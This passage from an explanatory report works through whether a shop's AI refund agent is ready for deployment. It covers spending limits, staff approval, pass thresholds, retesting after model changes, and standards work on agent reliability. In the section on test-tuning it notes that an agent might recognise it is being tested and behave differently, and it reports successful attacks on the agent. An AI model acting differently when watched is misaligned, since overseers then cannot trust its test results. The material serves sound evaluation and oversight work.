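Lowering the limit from $1,000 to $100 cuts the testing by nine-tenths, with no improvement in the model. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. The reduction in testing is justified only if the gateway enforces the limit, so the gateway tests come first. It also applies only to financial losses, since a $20 limit does not reduce the harm from a leaked address.

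The records make it possible to check the other results. The 250 test runs count as evidence about the live agent only if the records show that the tests used the same model, harness and instructions as the live agent. The 75% in the table comes from approval logs, and if those logs are incomplete, nobody can tell how many wrong proposals staff let through.

### The verdict on the refund agent

Reliability standards should depend on how much the agent does on its own. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* recommends minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before deployment, and treats reliability as a strict precondition when nobody reviews the agent's work. The shop therefore sets two groups of thresholds before it looks at the results, one for an agent that needs approval for every refund and one for an agent that can pay refunds of up to $100 without approval.

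The agent fails at first under both. The gateway allowed one of 60 forbidden requests, and two of 400 refunds had no matching approval. The floor for each is zero, so the launch stops, although an average would have absorbed both results easily. Suppose the engineers close the gap, the gateway then refuses all 60 requests, and the two refunds turn out to be payments that staff made by hand. The results are then as follows:

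| Measurement | Result | Floor with approval | Floor without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 91.2%, with a range of 85% to 98% | Range above 80%: met | Range above 80%: met |
| Success with typos and slang | 43 of 50 | At least 40: met | At least 40: met |
| Forbidden requests allowed | 0 of 60 | None: met | None: met |
| Unexplained refunds | 0 of 400 | None: met | None: met |
| Past refunds reconstructed from records | 45 of 50 | At least 45: met | At least 45: met |
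| Successful attacks | 5 of 1,000 attempts | At most 1%: met | None: not met |
| Unauthorised refunds in ordinary tests | None in 250 runs of 50 tasks, so a rate of up to 5.8% | Possible loss of at most $2,500 a month: met | Rate of at most 0.1%: not met |

Suppose the 22 failed runs were wrongly refused claims, underpayments and needless handovers. Customers are likely to complain about the first two, and staff can then correct them, so the shop sets the same success floor for both arrangements.

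The decision depends on the last row. The shop gets 850 requests a month for $100 or less. At a rate of 5.8%, about 49 of them would lead to an unauthorised refund. Staff caught 15 of 20 planted mistakes, so they would miss about 12 of the 49, a loss of roughly $1,200 a month at $100 each. The sample is small, and the true catch rate could be as low as 51%. The loss would then be about $2,400 a month, which still meets the floor.

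This is a much looser standard than 10 cents per request. The shop can justify it for a trial, because staff see every proposal and can stop the agent after the first few bad ones. If the agent could act without their approval, the shop might not notice a problem until it checked the monthly accounts.

The evidence therefore supports deploying the agent if someone approves every refund, but not letting it run unattended. The tests don't show that the agent would make 49 unauthorised refunds a month, but 50 different tasks are too few to rule it out. Even if all 250 runs counted as independent, the upper bound would be 1.2%, twelve times the floor. The five successful attacks are a separate obstacle, especially if they all came from one weak scenario.

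In the draft's terms, this would be a Level 2 Profile at tier T2 if staff really review the refunds. Hsu and colleagues would move the agent to T3 if the logs showed that staff approved refunds reflexively, whatever the software's settings. They don't say what catch rate is good enough, so the shop should also record how long staff spend on each proposal and how often they change or reject one.

### What would change the verdict

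The shop can collect the missing evidence from the agent's proposals while staff approve refunds. Showing that at most 0.1% of proposals are unauthorised refunds takes 2,995 clean proposals if reviewers notice every unauthorised one. If they notice only 75%, a true rate of 0.1% would appear as 0.075%, so the shop needs 3,993 clean proposals. At 850 proposals a month, that takes nearly five months.

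With a smaller limit of $20, the tolerable mistake rate is 0.5%, and 798 clean proposals are enough to show that the agent's rate is no higher, after the same correction for missed mistakes. The shop could therefore let the agent pay refunds of up to $20 alone sooner, after about a month, if mistakes are no more common on small refunds than on large ones. Before either step, the shop has to fix the scenario in which attacks worked, have someone skilled attack the agent again, and put the limits per customer and per day in place.

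Planting more wrong proposals would also help. If staff caught 95 of 100, the shop could be more confident in the catch rate and would need fewer clean proposals.

### Retesting after a change

The supplier may replace the model before the five months are over. Under the draft, a change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour normally voids the Profile. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a bank whose agent helps resolve payment problems. When the supplier releases a new model version, the bank suspends the Profile until it has retested the agent.

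A new model doesn't make every result obsolete, however. The shop can work out in advance what each kind of change affects:

| Change | Measure again | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success, robustness, attacks, unauthorised refunds | Gateway tests sent without the model |
| Limit raised to $150 | Gateway tests, possible loss, requests from $100 to $150 | Success on smaller requests |
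| New gateway rule | Forbidden requests allowed, legitimate requests refused | Checks for tampering with the logs |
| New approval screen | Share of planted mistakes that staff catch | Gateway tests |

According to Hsu and colleagues, researchers don't yet know which changes need a full retest and which need only a partial one. A cautious team would run its 50 tasks after any change and test further if the results changed. Unannounced changes are harder to handle. Princeton University recommends retesting at regular intervals to detect them, and Hsu and colleagues suggest that a Profile could expire automatically unless its owner renews it with new evidence.

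When the model changes, the shop can reuse the five months of proposals if it has saved the requests and the decisions that staff approved. It can run the new model on all 3,993 requests in a test environment and investigate every difference. At 4 cents a run, this costs about $160 and might take a day or two, plus the time to examine the differences. Later qualifications can therefore take days instead of the months needed for the first. But if the new model asks a question that the old one didn't, the saved conversation won't contain a reply, and privacy rules may require the shop to delete messages before it needs them again. The shop also has to keep adding new requests, or it will end up choosing models that suit the old ones.

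This answers much of the objection that test results go out of date too quickly to be useful. It doesn't help with attacks, because attackers develop new methods even when the shop changes nothing.

### Cost, test-tuning and paid assessors

Testing costs money before the agent has saved any. Most of that cost is staff time, since 250 model runs at 4 cents each cost only $10. If two employees each spend five minutes working out the correct outcome of a request, 50 tasks take about eight hours of staff time and 2,995 take about 500. A small shop can't reasonably write thousands of tests by hand, but reviewing live proposals produces the same kind of evidence from work that staff are already doing.

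Independent verification is harder for a small company to afford. Hsu and colleagues reserve it for riskier agents and expect the first two levels to be cheap, although they have no cost figures yet. Their plan lets them stop if even Level 1 Profiles prove too expensive or don't help anyone decide. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), the association MLCommons told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that shared tests would spread the cost across an industry.

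Once a floor affects sales, suppliers have a reason to train for the test. Hsu and colleagues propose comparing companies on a hidden set of scenarios that changes regularly. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST is taking a similar approach with a platform that grades models on exclusive data. Hidden data makes it harder to memorise answers, but an agent might still recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, which Hsu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The shop's best protection is to keep checking random live refunds, because a supplier can't train on requests that customers haven't made yet.

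An assessor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. MLCommons argues that evidence is more credible when the seller doesn't produce it, and that a neutral body can separate results from commercial interests. This is only a partial answer, since MLCommons's own members and partners include many leading technology companies. Hsu and colleagues leave for a later stage the rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest, and whether a registry should recheck a sample of Profiles. Signed inputs and saved traces would let a second assessor repeat the work and expose false results, but they would be less effective against an assessor who chose easy tests. Until there are rules on this, buyers should put little trust in the label "independently verified" unless they can see the list of tests and who paid for them. Within the organization, someone other than the engineer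 who built the agent should set the minimum results required for deployment.

### How far standards bodies have got

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols for agents, and researching security and identity. The guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's nonbinding frameworks often influence procurement and supervision.

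Related NIST work is still at an early stage. In October, the blog post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for managing agents' identities. In November, NIST released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them. The taxonomy is meant to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides (Hamin, 2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*), and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December (NIST, 2026). A shared vocabulary would make attack results easier to compare, but a shop would still have to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

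Hsu and colleagues report that in April 2026 the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on model risk. In July, by contrast, Singapore's financial regulator and industry partners published a reference model for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action.

It is too early to set common pass marks because methods for measuring agents are still unsettled. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, government bodies from several countries compared methods for testing agents. Two AI judges disagreed with human graders about the safety of an agent's behaviour in about 23% and 28% of cases, and for most languages the judges were more lenient. With differences that large, whether an agent meets a safety floor could depend on the grader.

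Since June 2025, MLCommons has been working with AI developers, universities and other organisations on an open standard for agent reliability. The plan for Agent Reliability Profiles has five stages, and the first is to agree on the vocabulary. Hsu and colleagues will count that stage as a success if two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.
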